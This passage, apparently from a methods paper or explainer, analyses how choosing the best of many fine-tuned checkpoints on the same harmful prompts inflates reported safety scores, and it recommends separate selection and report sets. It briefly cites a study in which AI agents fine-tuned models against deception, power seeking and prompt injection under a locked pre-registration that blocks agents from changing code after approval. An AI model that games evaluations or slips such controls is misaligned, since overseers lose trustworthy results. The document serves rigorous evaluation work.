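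The share of that lead due to luck is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the random error divided by the total variance, which is 3/(3 + 4), or 43%. So about 2.3 points of the lead come from luck and 3.1 from a real difference in safety. The sweep did find a safer model than average, with a true rate of about 6.9% compared with 10%, but the researcher would report 4.6%.

Both corrections can apply at once. If the scores also have a correlation of 0.8 from the shared prompts, the individual error falls to 0.77 points, and the inflation is only about 0.6 points. This case, with high correlation and real differences, is probably closer to an ordinary learning-rate sweep than the case that gives 3.5 points in the table, but a researcher would have to check her own score matrix to know.

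Most of the remaining inflation comes from near-ties. With two candidates, independent scores and 300 prompts, the inflation is about 1 point if both candidates have a true rate of 10%. It falls to about 0.2 points if one has a true rate of 10% and the other 15%, because luck rarely changes the winner. So if only five candidates in a sweep of 30 are close to the lead, the column for five candidates is a better guide than the column for 30. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned on two separate data sets, the same configuration often won on both, as one would expect when there is a clear leader.

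Two checkpoints saved 25 steps apart in the same run will often have nearly the same true rate, so chance can easily determine which one scores better. But they will also tend to give the same answers, so their scores will differ less by chance. A wide sweep with many saved checkpoints can therefore have a large k and still add only modestly to the inflation.

### When the best score is zero

The bell curve is a poor approximation for very safe models. With a true rate of 1% and 300 prompts, the standard error is 0.57 points, and the formula for 30 candidates gives an inflation of 1.2 points. The winner's measured harmfulness rate would then be below zero, which is impossible.

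For these models it is easier to calculate the chance of a perfect score directly. A candidate with a true harmful-answer rate of 1% scores 0 out of 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. That would be fairly surprising for a model chosen in advance. But if 30 such candidates have independent scores, the probability that at least one is perfect is 1 − (1 − 0.049)³⁰, or 78%. Selecting the lowest score reduces the average reported rate from 1% to about 0.07%.

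Correlation between candidates also reduces the chance that at least one gets a perfect score. That chance is 78% if the 30 candidates are independent and 4.9% if they always give the same verdicts, so the chance for a real sweep is somewhere in between.

Zero harmful answers out of 300 would normally let a researcher claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. If she picked the best of 30 settings, the cautious claim is that the rate is below 2.1%. To support the original claim with the same sweep, she would need zero harmful answers on about 634 prompts. This calculation allows for the scores being independent, so a sweep with highly correlated scores would need fewer prompts.

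A perfect score is also a poor way to choose among safe models. In the independent case, 30 candidates with a true rate of 1% will produce one or two perfect scores on average, and those candidates are no safer than the rest.

### Noise from the training runs

A claim about the recipe also has to allow for run noise. The 30 candidates come from only five training runs, so there are only five independent draws of run noise, and the right factor is m_5, or 1.16.

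The last input to the calculation is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed. Fraser and colleagues provide some evidence of its size. They fine-tuned two models on two instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. They tested every checkpoint on 440 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with ten prompts in each of 44 categories. The largest gap they found between seeds was 9 percentage points.

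That gap separates the best and worst of five models, so it is larger than the standard deviation. Five draws from a normal distribution span 2.33 standard deviations on average, which suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. Choosing the best of five equally good learning rates would then make the recipe look about 1.16 × 3.9 = 4.5 points safer than it is. Treating the 30 checkpoints as independent runs would overestimate this inflation at 8 points.

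Even 4.5 points is probably too high for the running example. Fraser and colleagues singled out the largest gap among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch, so its size is partly due to luck. The gap also includes some randomness in the models' answers. Their models gave harmful answers to most of the prompts, and a model that does so only 10% of the time may vary less between seeds. If the standard deviation were 1 point, run noise would inflate the score by 1.2 points, and if it were 2 points, by 2.3.

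The total inflation is at most the sum of the inflation from run noise and the inflation from prompt noise. It can be less than the sum because the luckiest training run may not be the luckiest on the prompts.

Run noise can also reverse a comparison. Fraser and colleagues found that the Llama models were more harmful on average when the wording was more random. But the ranges across seeds overlapped heavily, so they warn that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model might have reached a different conclusion.

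### When earlier scores decide what to try next

The calculations above apply to candidates that the researcher fixed before scoring any of them, so adaptive tuning needs separate treatment. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) name hyperparameter tuning (choosing settings such as the learning rate) as a prominent example of reusing test data adaptively.

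For a fixed list, two standard results give a guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of n independent values strays far from its true mean. The union bound says that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. Blum and Hardt combine these results to show that, for k fixed candidates, the probability that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most

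2k · exp(−2ε²n).

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln(40k)/(2n)). For 30 candidates and 300 prompts, ε is 10.9 points. This is much larger than the 3.5 points calculated earlier because it holds for any true rate and covers unlucky sweeps as well as average ones. The bound is mainly useful for showing that the error grows as √(log k/n). With 3,000 candidates instead of 30, it rises only to 14.0 points. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method of estimating the best score can guarantee an error of a smaller order, even when the candidates are fixed in advance.

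Adaptive choices can make the error grow much faster. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, consider an analyst who asks for several averages from the same data. The amount of data she needs grows with the logarithm of the number of questions if she fixes them in advance, but it can grow in direct proportion to that number if each question can depend on earlier answers and she receives plain averages. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give the corresponding worst-case error for a prediction task with two labels as √(k/n), up to a constant, where k is the number of queries and n is the number of test examples. Going from 30 to 3,000 queries multiplies √k by 10, but √(log k) by only about 1.5. The 2019 paper also shows that the worst-case error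 is smaller for tasks with more labels.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Blum and Hardt demonstrate the faster growth with an attack on a competition leaderboard. Competitors predict a list of hidden labels, each 0 or 1, and the website reports the error rate of every submission. The attacker submits k lists of random guesses and keeps those with an error rate of 50% or less. She then combines them by majority vote, so each position in the final submission gets the label that appears there most often among those lists.

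By luck, each of these lists does slightly better than chance on the labels used to score the leaderboard. The majority vote combines these small advantages, so the final submission beats chance on those labels by an amount that grows as √(k/n). In the simulation, 4,000 labels determined the leaderboard score and another 8,000 were used as an independent test. As k grew, the submission's leaderboard score improved, but its error rate on the independent labels stayed close to 50%.

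Combining random lists lowers the measured error rate more than picking the best one, although neither method has any real ability to predict the labels. With 4,000 labels, the best of 400 random lists would have an error rate of about 47.7% on average. A majority vote among the better half of the same lists would lower it to about 43%.

An analyst can make the same mistake without trying to cheat. In their 2014 paper, Dwork and colleagues describe a dataset of n points with d attributes that are all pure noise. The analyst checks whether each attribute has a positive or negative average in her sample, then builds a score that counts all of them in the direction she found. The true average of any such score is zero, but on her sample it is √(2d/(πn)), which is about 0.25 for 100 attributes and 1,000 data points. The best single attribute would show only about 0.09. The score's average is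 higher because it combines the little information about the sample that she got from each sign.

### Why a fixed grid limits the damage

A researcher who sweeps learning rates and step counts can't carry out this attack, because she can't combine the scores into a new model that matches the evaluation prompt by prompt. She has to choose a candidate from her grid, the list of settings and checkpoints she fixed in advance. If she trains adaptively, for example by starting in the middle of the grid and dropping learning rates that do badly, her final choice must still come from that grid.

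The union bound then applies however she searches. If the chosen candidate has a misleading score, at least one candidate in the grid does, and the probability of that doesn't depend on the order in which she looks. Dwork and colleagues (2015) state this as a theorem. If a procedure can return only one of N possible results, and each would be misleading with probability at most β if fixed in advance, then the result it returns is misleading with probability at most N × β.

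In the running example, a candidate with a true rate of 10% has about a 0.13% chance of scoring 5% or lower. If all 30 candidates have that true rate, any search among them has at most 30 times that chance of ending with such a score, or about 3.8%. This limit also applies to an adaptive search that trains only 12 of the 30, because it can't find a score lower than the lowest in the full grid.

The majority vote in the leaderboard attack isn't limited by this bound because there are 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of 4,000 labels. For that number, the formula for fixed candidates allows an error of more than 50 points, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

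To use the argument, the researcher must count every candidate she could have chosen, including those she never trained. Suppose an automatic search can pick any learning rate from 1×10⁻⁶ to 1×10⁻⁴, rounded to one significant figure, and any of 20 checkpoints. That makes 19 × 20 = 380 candidates. Even if all of them were equally safe and had independent scores, the expected inflation with 300 prompts would be at most about 5 points, compared with 3.5 for the grid of 30.

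The grid must also include the random seeds. If a learning rate gives a disappointing score and the researcher retrains with a new seed, she adds a candidate that was not on her original list. A few planned repeats make little difference to the count, but the argument depends on a limit to the number of candidates, and repeating runs until one scores well removes that limit.

### Changes outside the grid

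Researchers often change more than the learning rate and step count. After a disappointing sweep, they might try another loss function (the quantity that training minimises), adjust the mix of training data, rewrite the system prompt that accompanies every request, or switch judges. The same argument applies if they listed the options beforehand, because Dwork and colleagues show that the numbers of possible outcomes at successive steps multiply. With 30 training candidates, three losses, four data mixes, five system prompts and two judges, the total is 3,600 possible outcomes. If the candidates were equally safe, the inflation would be at most about 6 points.

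Including the choice of judge in the sweep also adds a bias that testing on fresh prompts can't remove, because a search for the lowest harmfulness rate will favour the more lenient judge.

In practice, researchers rarely list all these options in advance. They invent new ones in response to the scores, so nobody can say afterwards how many models they might have ended up with. Automated prompt tuning is designed to work this way. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that generate instructions for a language model, score them on benchmark questions and refine them over several rounds. It distinguishes the winning instructions' score from the performance the whole tuning procedure would achieve on new questions. The two are the same only when there is no search. In the paper's experiments on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, reporting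 the winner's score could overstate performance and could change whether the tuned or default instructions were chosen.

An open-ended search can inflate the score by less than the worst case. Blum and Hardt say that an analyst who keeps a change only when it clearly beats the previous best learns little about the test data. Each new record makes it harder for luck alone to produce another, so in their attack the number of lucky records grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. They use this to explain why people who repeatedly reuse test data sometimes overfit very little. They also found little overfitting in the photo-quality competition.

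That explanation assumes that the analyst uses only the overall score. A safety researcher usually also has the model's answer to every prompt. A harmfulness rate from 300 prompts has only 301 possible values, but the individual verdicts have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns. If she reads the failures and notices that many involve fraud, she may add examples of refusing fraud to the training data. The next model may be safer, but she has fitted it to the weaknesses these prompts exposed. If her training examples closely resemble the failed prompts, the problem is much closer to leakage than to choosing a lucky checkpoint, and none of the calculations above can limit how much it inflates the score.

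## How much inflation experiments have measured

When researchers train about 30 models and pick the one with the best test score, that score is typically too high by about 0.1 percentage points on a test set of 11,000 examples, and by one to two points on a set of several hundred. These errors are well below what the formula for equally good, independent candidates predicts. They were measured on image and language tasks where models usually score between 55% and 95%. A one-point error matters more in safety evaluations, which often use only a few hundred prompts and find harmfulness rates of 10% or less.

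### The Delft experiment

Fregonara and colleagues at Delft University of Technology measured the effect on five benchmarks. In CIFAR-10, models sort small colour photographs into ten classes. MNIST-1D is a simplified form of handwritten-digit recognition. The other three come from GLUE, a collection of language tasks. In these, models decide whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The team trained its image models from scratch but fine-tuned existing language models for the GLUE tasks, so the GLUE experiments are closest to safety fine-tuning.

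The team tested eight model architectures on each benchmark and ran 30 searches for each architecture. For each search, the team made a new random split of the data into training, validation and test sets, with the last two equal in size. It then drew 30 random configurations, each with its own learning rate, random seed and other settings, and trained a model with each. This produced 7,200 models per benchmark (8 × 30 × 30) and 36,000 in total.

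At the end of each search, the team picked the model with the best validation accuracy and the model with the best test accuracy. It then compared the two on the test set:

gap = test accuracy of the test-tuned model − test accuracy of the validation-tuned model.

The gap can't be negative, because the test-tuned model has the highest test accuracy of the 30.

The average gap is also a good estimate of selection inflation. The validation and test sets are random samples of the same size, so models chosen with either are equally good on average. The validation-tuned models' test scores are unbiased, so if the test-tuned models score higher on average, the difference is due to luck on the test set.

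The table below shows the published gaps, averaged over the eight architectures. The formula column shows the result of the earlier calculation, m₃₀ × √(p(1 − p)/n), using the architectures' average accuracy. All gaps are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Mean gap | Range across architectures | Gap from the formula | Searches with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.47 | 48% |
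| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.20–0.85 | 1.8 | 20% |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 0.99–1.58 | 2.7 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 0.72–1.56 | 3.7 | 41% |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 1.26–2.81 | 4.2 | 26% |

Test-tuning gave a statistically significant advantage for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark. On most benchmarks, about three configurations were enough to make the advantage significant, but CIFAR-10 took about 13.

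The measured gaps are between a quarter and a half of what the formula gives, as we would expect after correcting for shared test examples and real differences between candidates. Many searches had no gap, nearly always because the same configuration won on both sets. That happened less often on the GLUE tasks, which Fregonara and colleagues attribute to small test sets and noisy fine-tuning. The range of settings probably contributed too. For GLUE, the team searched close to values that earlier papers had recommended, so more of the 30 candidates were likely to score close to the best one. A safety researcher who sweeps a narrow range of sensible learning rates is in a similar position.

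### Rankings and ordinary variation

Fregonara and colleagues call the effect small because it is usually less than the variation between searches. For 35 of the 40 combinations, the mean gap was smaller than the standard deviation of the validation-tuned model's test accuracy across the 30 searches. The gap was about half the standard deviation on the image benchmarks, and the highest ratio of gap to standard deviation was 1.25, for one model on RTE.

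This comparison shows that a reader couldn't detect the inflation in a single result. The inflation still matters because averaging more test-tuned results doesn't remove it. Variation between searches can raise or lower a score, so it averages out over repeated searches, but selection inflation always favours the researcher.

The team's stronger argument is that tuning every architecture on the test set barely changed their ranking. The order of the eight architectures stayed the same on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and RTE. On MRPC and CoLA, one neighbouring pair swapped places, but in both cases the two models were too close to separate. The best model stayed the best on all five benchmarks.

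However, these rankings average 30 searches per architecture, while a paper proposing a safety method may use only one. On MRPC, the top two models differ by 0.27 points and single-search results have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so one search could easily put them in the wrong order under either rule.

The rankings also held because every architecture was tuned the same way. If only one researcher tunes on the test set, her model can overtake a better one. On MRPC, DeBERTa-v3-small ranks first with 86.23% and RoBERTa-base second with 85.96% when both are tuned on validation data. Tuned on the test set, RoBERTa-base scores 87.13%, which would put it first if DeBERTa-v3-small were still tuned on validation data. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison favours the test-tuned model.

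They also checked whether the advantage on CIFAR-10 carried over to new images, using CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 photographs that other researchers had collected to resemble the original data. The advantage disappeared there, with the validation-tuned models averaging 86.16% and the test-tuned models 86.12%. When they used CIFAR-10.1 itself to choose the models, the average score on it rose to 86.55%.

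That last figure can be used to check the square-root law, which says that inflation shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of test examples. Scaling the 0.12-point gap from 11,040 images to 2,000, and allowing for the lower accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, gives a prediction of about 0.4 points. The observed advantage was 0.39 points over the validation-tuned models and 0.43 over the test-tuned ones. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from only one set of images.

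### Estimating the gap for a safety evaluation

The same law gives a rough estimate for a safety evaluation. The middle column below rescales the mean gap on each of the five benchmarks to fewer prompts. The last column also adjusts for a harmfulness rate of 10%, which varies less by chance than an accuracy of 60% and more than an accuracy of 94%.

| Prompts | Gap after rescaling (points) | Gap at a 10% harmfulness rate (points) |
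|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3–4.1 | 1.6–2.9 |
| 200 | 0.9–2.9 | 1.1–2.0 |
| 300 | 0.7–2.3 | 0.9–1.7 |
| 400 | 0.6–2.0 | 0.8–1.4 |

In the running example, with 30 candidates and 300 prompts, the reported rate would be about 0.9 to 1.7 points too low. This is more than the 0.6 points calculated earlier for highly correlated candidates with real differences in safety, and less than the 3.5 points for independent candidates that are equally safe.

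The lower figures come from CIFAR-10 and are probably too low. Real differences between the candidates usually determine which one wins on 11,040 images, but chance does so more often on 300 prompts, so inflation grows faster than the square-root law predicts as the evaluation set shrinks. The figures from RTE and MRPC are a better guide because they come from fine-tuned language models and need much less rescaling.

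A one-point gap matters little when accuracy is 94%. When the true harmfulness rate is 5%, the same method gives an inflation of 0.7 to 1.2 points with 300 prompts, so the published figure would understate the rate by between an eighth and a quarter.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should be able to tune on the test set as long as they disclose it. They describe their results as evidence to "normalize" the practice, and they encourage researchers to report it openly.

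These results suggest that if a safety paper compares several fine-tuning methods and tunes them all on the same prompts with equal effort, its ranking of the methods is probably about as reliable as it would be with separate selection prompts. Reporting the number of candidates and prompts also helps, because readers can then estimate the inflation.

But people also use a harmfulness rate as an absolute figure. Before releasing a model, a company may want to know whether it answers fewer than 5% of harmful requests, which a stable ranking doesn't show. Fregonara and colleagues found that test-tuning raised nearly every model's score by a similar amount, which preserves the ranking but makes the absolute scores too good.

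Their experiment also leaves out two things that could make the inflation larger. They used random search, in which earlier scores don't affect what the researcher tries next, and they say Bayesian optimisation or manual tuning could produce larger gaps. They also measured one search at a time, so their figures don't include the effect of many research groups reusing the same test set for years.

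Most of their searches tried only 30 configurations. When they reran one MNIST-1D network with 100, the share of searches with no gap hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. But they also enlarged the test set from about 736 examples to 10,000, which makes the best model easier to identify, so the rerun doesn't show what a longer search would do on a small test set.

The gap also excludes run noise. The team trained each configuration with its own random seed and scored the same trained models on both sets, so a lucky seed improved both scores and its benefit largely cancelled out. A claim about a recipe could therefore be wrong by more than these gaps.

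### Earlier studies of reused test sets

Before the Delft experiment, researchers had mostly looked for inflation in benchmarks that the whole field had reused for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs for CIFAR-10 by a process close to the original one and found that accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). The following year, they extended the work to ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, and found that accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

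These falls look like strong evidence of tuning on the test set, but the team concluded that tuning was an unlikely cause. It divided the difference in error between the old test set S and the new one S′ into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

L_S and L_S′ are the error rates on the two test sets, and L_D and L_D′ are the true error rates on the kinds of images those sets came from. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which is the error due to fitting models to the old test set and includes selection inflation. The second is the effect of any difference between the old and new kinds of images, and the third is sampling luck in the new set.

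The first two parts can't be separated by looking at a single model, so Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Later models, which had gone through more rounds of tuning on the same test set, lost less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones did. They should have lost more if that tuning had produced much of their apparent progress. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older one fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed.

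The team's preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. When the team built an ImageNet test set from only the easiest candidate images, models scored almost as well as they had on the original. Likewise, if a safety researcher's model does worse on newly written harmful prompts, the new prompts may be harder, so the drop alone doesn't measure selection inflation.

These studies could rule out an adaptivity gap of many points, but not a small one. Their new test sets had 2,000 and 10,000 images, which left each score uncertain by about a point, so they could not have detected an inflation of 0.12 points like the one in the Delft experiment.

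The competition site Kaggle shows competitors a public ranking while they work, then decides the winners on test data it has kept back. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and final results of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One reason for these reassuring results is that models for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong. The two models in a pair agreed on 85% of images on average. Models with the same accuracy but independent mistakes would have agreed on only 62%.

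In the earlier formula, this lowers the disagreement rate from 38% to 15%, which reduces selection inflation by a little over a third. Mania and colleagues also found high similarity among models from a large random search over settings, which resembles a sweep more closely than a collection of famous models does.

Inflation also depends on the size of the test set. For 50,000 ImageNet images and a typical accuracy of 75.6%, Mania and colleagues calculated that researchers could score about 257,000 models chosen in advance and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the truth. Allowing for similarity between models raised that number about fourfold. With 300 prompts and a harmfulness rate of 10%, the margin of error for a single model chosen in advance is 3.4 percentage points.

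### When to stop adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches an image model to resist tiny changes designed to fool it. As with safety fine-tuning, training for longer can make the model less robust, so the choice of checkpoint matters a great deal.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured the error rate under attack throughout training. On CIFAR-10, it fell to 43.2% and then rose to 51.4% by the end. For two models trained on ImageNet, the best and final checkpoints differed by 22.8 and 31.8 percentage points.

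Researchers who reported the best checkpoint had often used the test set to find it, so Rice and colleagues tested whether that inflated the results. They chose a checkpoint using 1,000 training images set aside for validation. Its test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. The 0.2-point difference is a rough estimate because it comes from one training run. Still, nearly all the benefit of stopping early was real, because robustness varied so much during training that even 1,000 images were enough to find a good time to stop.

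Choosing checkpoints differently for different methods distorted comparisons between them by far more than 0.2 points. A method called TRADES had a reported error of 43.4%, which many researchers regarded as a substantial advance over ordinary adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on choosing an early checkpoint by its test score. In their reproduction, TRADES had an error of 44.1% at its best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end of training. When they chose the checkpoint for ordinary adversarial training the same way, its error was 42.3%, slightly lower than the reported figure for TRADES.

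### Choosing with examples from the test domain

Choosing settings with test data can also lead to a better model, and readers can easily mistake that improvement for inflation. In domain generalization, researchers train a model on several kinds of data, such as photographs and paintings, and test it on a kind it hasn't seen, such as cartoons. They have no natural validation set, because using any cartoons to choose settings would reveal information about the test.

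*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ways of choosing among 20 configurations. One used held-out examples from the training domains. Another, called an oracle, used examples from the test domain. For the standard training method, average accuracy over seven datasets was 67.0% with the first and 68.9% with the oracle.

The oracle used 20% of the test domain's examples to choose models, and the reported scores came from the other 80%, so this difference of about two points isn't selection inflation. The oracle did better because examples from the test domain are a better guide to performance there. Likewise, a safety researcher who reports results on elaborate jailbreaks may end up with a worse checkpoint if she chooses it with simple harmful questions than if she chooses it with other jailbreaks.

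The choice of selection data also affected the ranking more than it did in the Delft experiment. The method IRM ranked eighth of nine with validation data from the training domains and second with the oracle. Most of its gain came from one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, where its accuracy rose from 51.8% to 70.2%. The nine averages were close together, so a large change on one dataset was enough to move IRM up the ranking.

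Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take a stricter view of disclosure than Fregonara and colleagues. They don't consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods, even with a separate split, and they ask researchers to label oracle results clearly and limit access to the test domain. In their oracle experiments, they allowed one query for each of the 20 configurations and didn't select among checkpoints.

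### Checkpoints of fine-tuned language models

Chang, Zhang and Wu's *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (September 2026) has the closest measurement to a safety researcher's choice of step count. They fine-tuned language models on mathematics and commonsense questions. Their main collection has 75 training runs, with 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints in each. In a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 points, so choosing between them seems worthwhile.

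To find out how much of the gain was luck, they split each run's evaluation questions into two random halves. They chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this for 200 random splits of each run and averaged the results.

The selected checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half of the questions used for choosing, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34). Almost all the apparent gain came from luck with the questions used for choosing. Each half contained about 660 questions for one mathematics benchmark, 250 for another, and 2,000 for the commonsense tasks, so many of these evaluations were larger than a typical set of harmful prompts.

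The selection inflation, 1.29 points before rounding, is about the same as the mean gap on MRPC in the Delft experiment. The selected checkpoint was hardly better than the last one, whereas Rice and colleagues found that stopping adversarial training at the right time made a model much more robust. Two searches can therefore have similar inflation but very different real gains.

Chang and colleagues also tried choosing a checkpoint without using the correct answers. For each question, they found the answer that most checkpoints in the run gave, then picked the checkpoint that agreed with those answers most often. The selected checkpoint still looked 0.31 points better on the questions used for choosing than on the others. Hiding the labels, or the judge's verdicts, reduces selection inflation but doesn't necessarily remove it.

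In a separate analysis, they chose checkpoints with about 300 validation questions and tested them on independent questions. Choosing by accuracy gave no clear improvement over keeping the last checkpoint, with an average difference of −0.01 points. Choosing by validation loss, a common alternative that measures how well the model predicts the reference answers, was about 0.8 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

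Very small evaluations are even less reliable. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained small models by rewarding correct answers and tested them on several sets of mathematics problems, including a contest with only 50. For one model, the checkpoints chosen with validation data averaged 52.5% on the contest, compared with 47.5% for the last checkpoints. But the validation-chosen results had a standard deviation of 13.9 points across three seeds, so the difference is weak evidence that validation helped. The study doesn't measure selection inflation, but a researcher who picked the best seed on those 50 problems could easily report a score that is much too high.

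Companies can create the same bias by submitting several models to a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that some companies could test many private versions on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score they preferred. On this site, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The study counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their ratings varied independently, the highest-rated would score about two standard errors above its true rating. Errors in these ratings are probably less correlated than errors on a fixed set of prompts, because each version receives different users' questions.

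### Refusal and harmfulness scores

None of these experiments measured selection inflation on refusal or harmfulness scores. Djuhera and colleagues came closest when they chose a SafeMERGE threshold with 20% of their prompts and scored it on the rest, but they didn't publish the held-out scores.

The inflation could be smaller in safety work than in the mathematics experiments, because harmfulness can differ by many points across learning rates and epochs. It could also be larger, because the safest candidates in a sweep may be nearly tied, and because researchers often adjust training after reading a model's failures, which none of these experiments allowed.

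Anyone who has kept a score matrix could measure the inflation without training another model, using the method Chang and colleagues used. It involves picking the safest eligible candidate on a random half of the prompts, scoring it on the other half, and averaging the difference between the two scores over many splits. With 300 prompts, each half would have only 150, so the estimate would overstate the inflation for the full set by a factor of about 1.4 if the square-root law holds.

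## Setting aside some prompts for the choice and others for the result

A researcher can keep selection inflation out of her published score by choosing a candidate with one group of prompts and scoring it on another. In the running example, she could choose with 100 of her 300 prompts and report the result on the other 200. This takes no extra training and reduces the answers she has to generate from 9,000 to 3,200, because only the chosen model answers the 200 report prompts. But she chooses with less information and publishes a less precise score.

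### The order of the steps

1. List the learning rates and checkpoints in the grid, and write down the rule for choosing among them.
2. Split the prompts into a selection set and a report set.
3. Train the candidates, score them on the selection set and apply the rule.
4. Freeze the choice, along with the judge, the system prompt and the settings for generating answers.
5. Score the frozen model on the report set once, and publish the result.
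6. If the claim is about the recipe, train the chosen setting again with several new seeds and score those models on the report set too.

Writing the rule down first stops the researcher from deciding, after seeing the scores, how much capability to trade for safety. She can still tune adaptively within the grid and read the failures on the selection set, as long as she doesn't use the report prompts while doing so.

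If the report score disappoints her and she tries another candidate, the report set has become a selection set. Suppose she has two equally safe candidates with independent scores and publishes the better result on the 200 report prompts. At a true rate of 10%, her figure will be about 1.2 percentage points too low on average. If she has to score the report set again because of a fault, such as a broken judge, she should say so.

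She should average only the new runs if she wants to make a claim about the recipe, because the original run may have won partly through a lucky seed. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of five new runs has a standard error of 0.9 points from run noise. Extra seeds don't reduce prompt noise, because every run is tested on the same 200 prompts.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a similar freeze enforced by software. In this Anthropic study, AI agents proposed and tested ways of fine-tuning small models to reduce problems such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent had to describe its method in writing before training, and the system locked that description before any score came back. An agent that edited its code after approval needed new approval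 before the evaluator would score its model.

### Keeping similar prompts together

Collections of harmful prompts often contain the same request more than once. Suppose "How do I forge a cheque?" is in the selection set and "Explain how to forge a cheque" is in the report set. A candidate chosen partly because it refuses the first will probably refuse the second too, so splitting the prompts doesn't remove all of the inflation.

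The researcher should therefore delete near-duplicates before splitting. To find them, she can compare the wording of each pair of prompts, then use a language model to look for pairs with similar meanings, and read the closest matches herself. If she wants to keep several versions of a request, such as paraphrases, translations or jailbreaks built around it, she should put them all in the same set.

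Collections with different names can also share prompts. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of attacks on language models, lists the prompts used in earlier evaluations, and one of those evaluations used 50 prompts from a larger collection called AdvBench. If a researcher chose a model using AdvBench and reported its score on those 50 prompts, every prompt used for the result would also have been used for the choice.

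Repeated requests also make an evaluation less informative than its size suggests. If each request appears in g versions, and the verdicts on two versions of a request have a correlation of r, then n prompts are worth about

n / (1 + (g − 1)r)

independent ones. For example, 300 prompts might consist of 100 requests in three versions each. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 150 independent prompts, which raises the standard error at a 10% harmfulness rate from 1.7 to 2.4 points. Chen and colleagues took a strict approach to this problem. They required at least 25 scorable examples in each safety benchmark, and when a benchmark generated many examples from templates, they counted only the underlying scenarios.

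### What each way of splitting can show

The researcher can split individual requests at random or reserve a whole harm category, source dataset or type of attack for the report set, and these two kinds of split support different claims.

| Way of splitting | What is new in the report set | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| By prompt | The requests | The model has this harmfulness rate on prompts like these |
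| By harm category | The kinds of harm | The model's safety extends to harms that didn't guide the choice |
| By source dataset | The collection and its style | The result doesn't depend on one collection |
| By attack type | The jailbreak technique | The model resists techniques that didn't guide the choice |

A random split by prompt directly remedies selection inflation, because both sets represent the same kinds of requests. She can make the two sets more alike by splitting within each category. With SORRY-Bench, for instance, she could use three of the ten prompts in each category for selection and the other seven for the report, which gives sets of 132 and 308 prompts.

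The other splits also test whether safety transfers to something new. That is a harder test, but the results are less certain than the number of prompts suggests. If she reserves four harm categories, her result depends heavily on which four she picked, however many prompts each contains.

Chen and colleagues required a held-out benchmark to test the same underlying problem as the benchmarks that guided the search, but with different material. For example, they treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate problems, because a remedy for one may not work for the other. For power seeking, they held out some of the games in a benchmark built from text adventures. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, they held out a benchmark where the model has to use software tools.

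As with the new ImageNet photographs, a worse score on a different benchmark may only mean that the new prompts are harder. Switching benchmarks can also change whether the fine-tuned model scores better or worse than the original. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics. At the end of training, its harmfulness rate was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on a set of prompts from BeaverTails.

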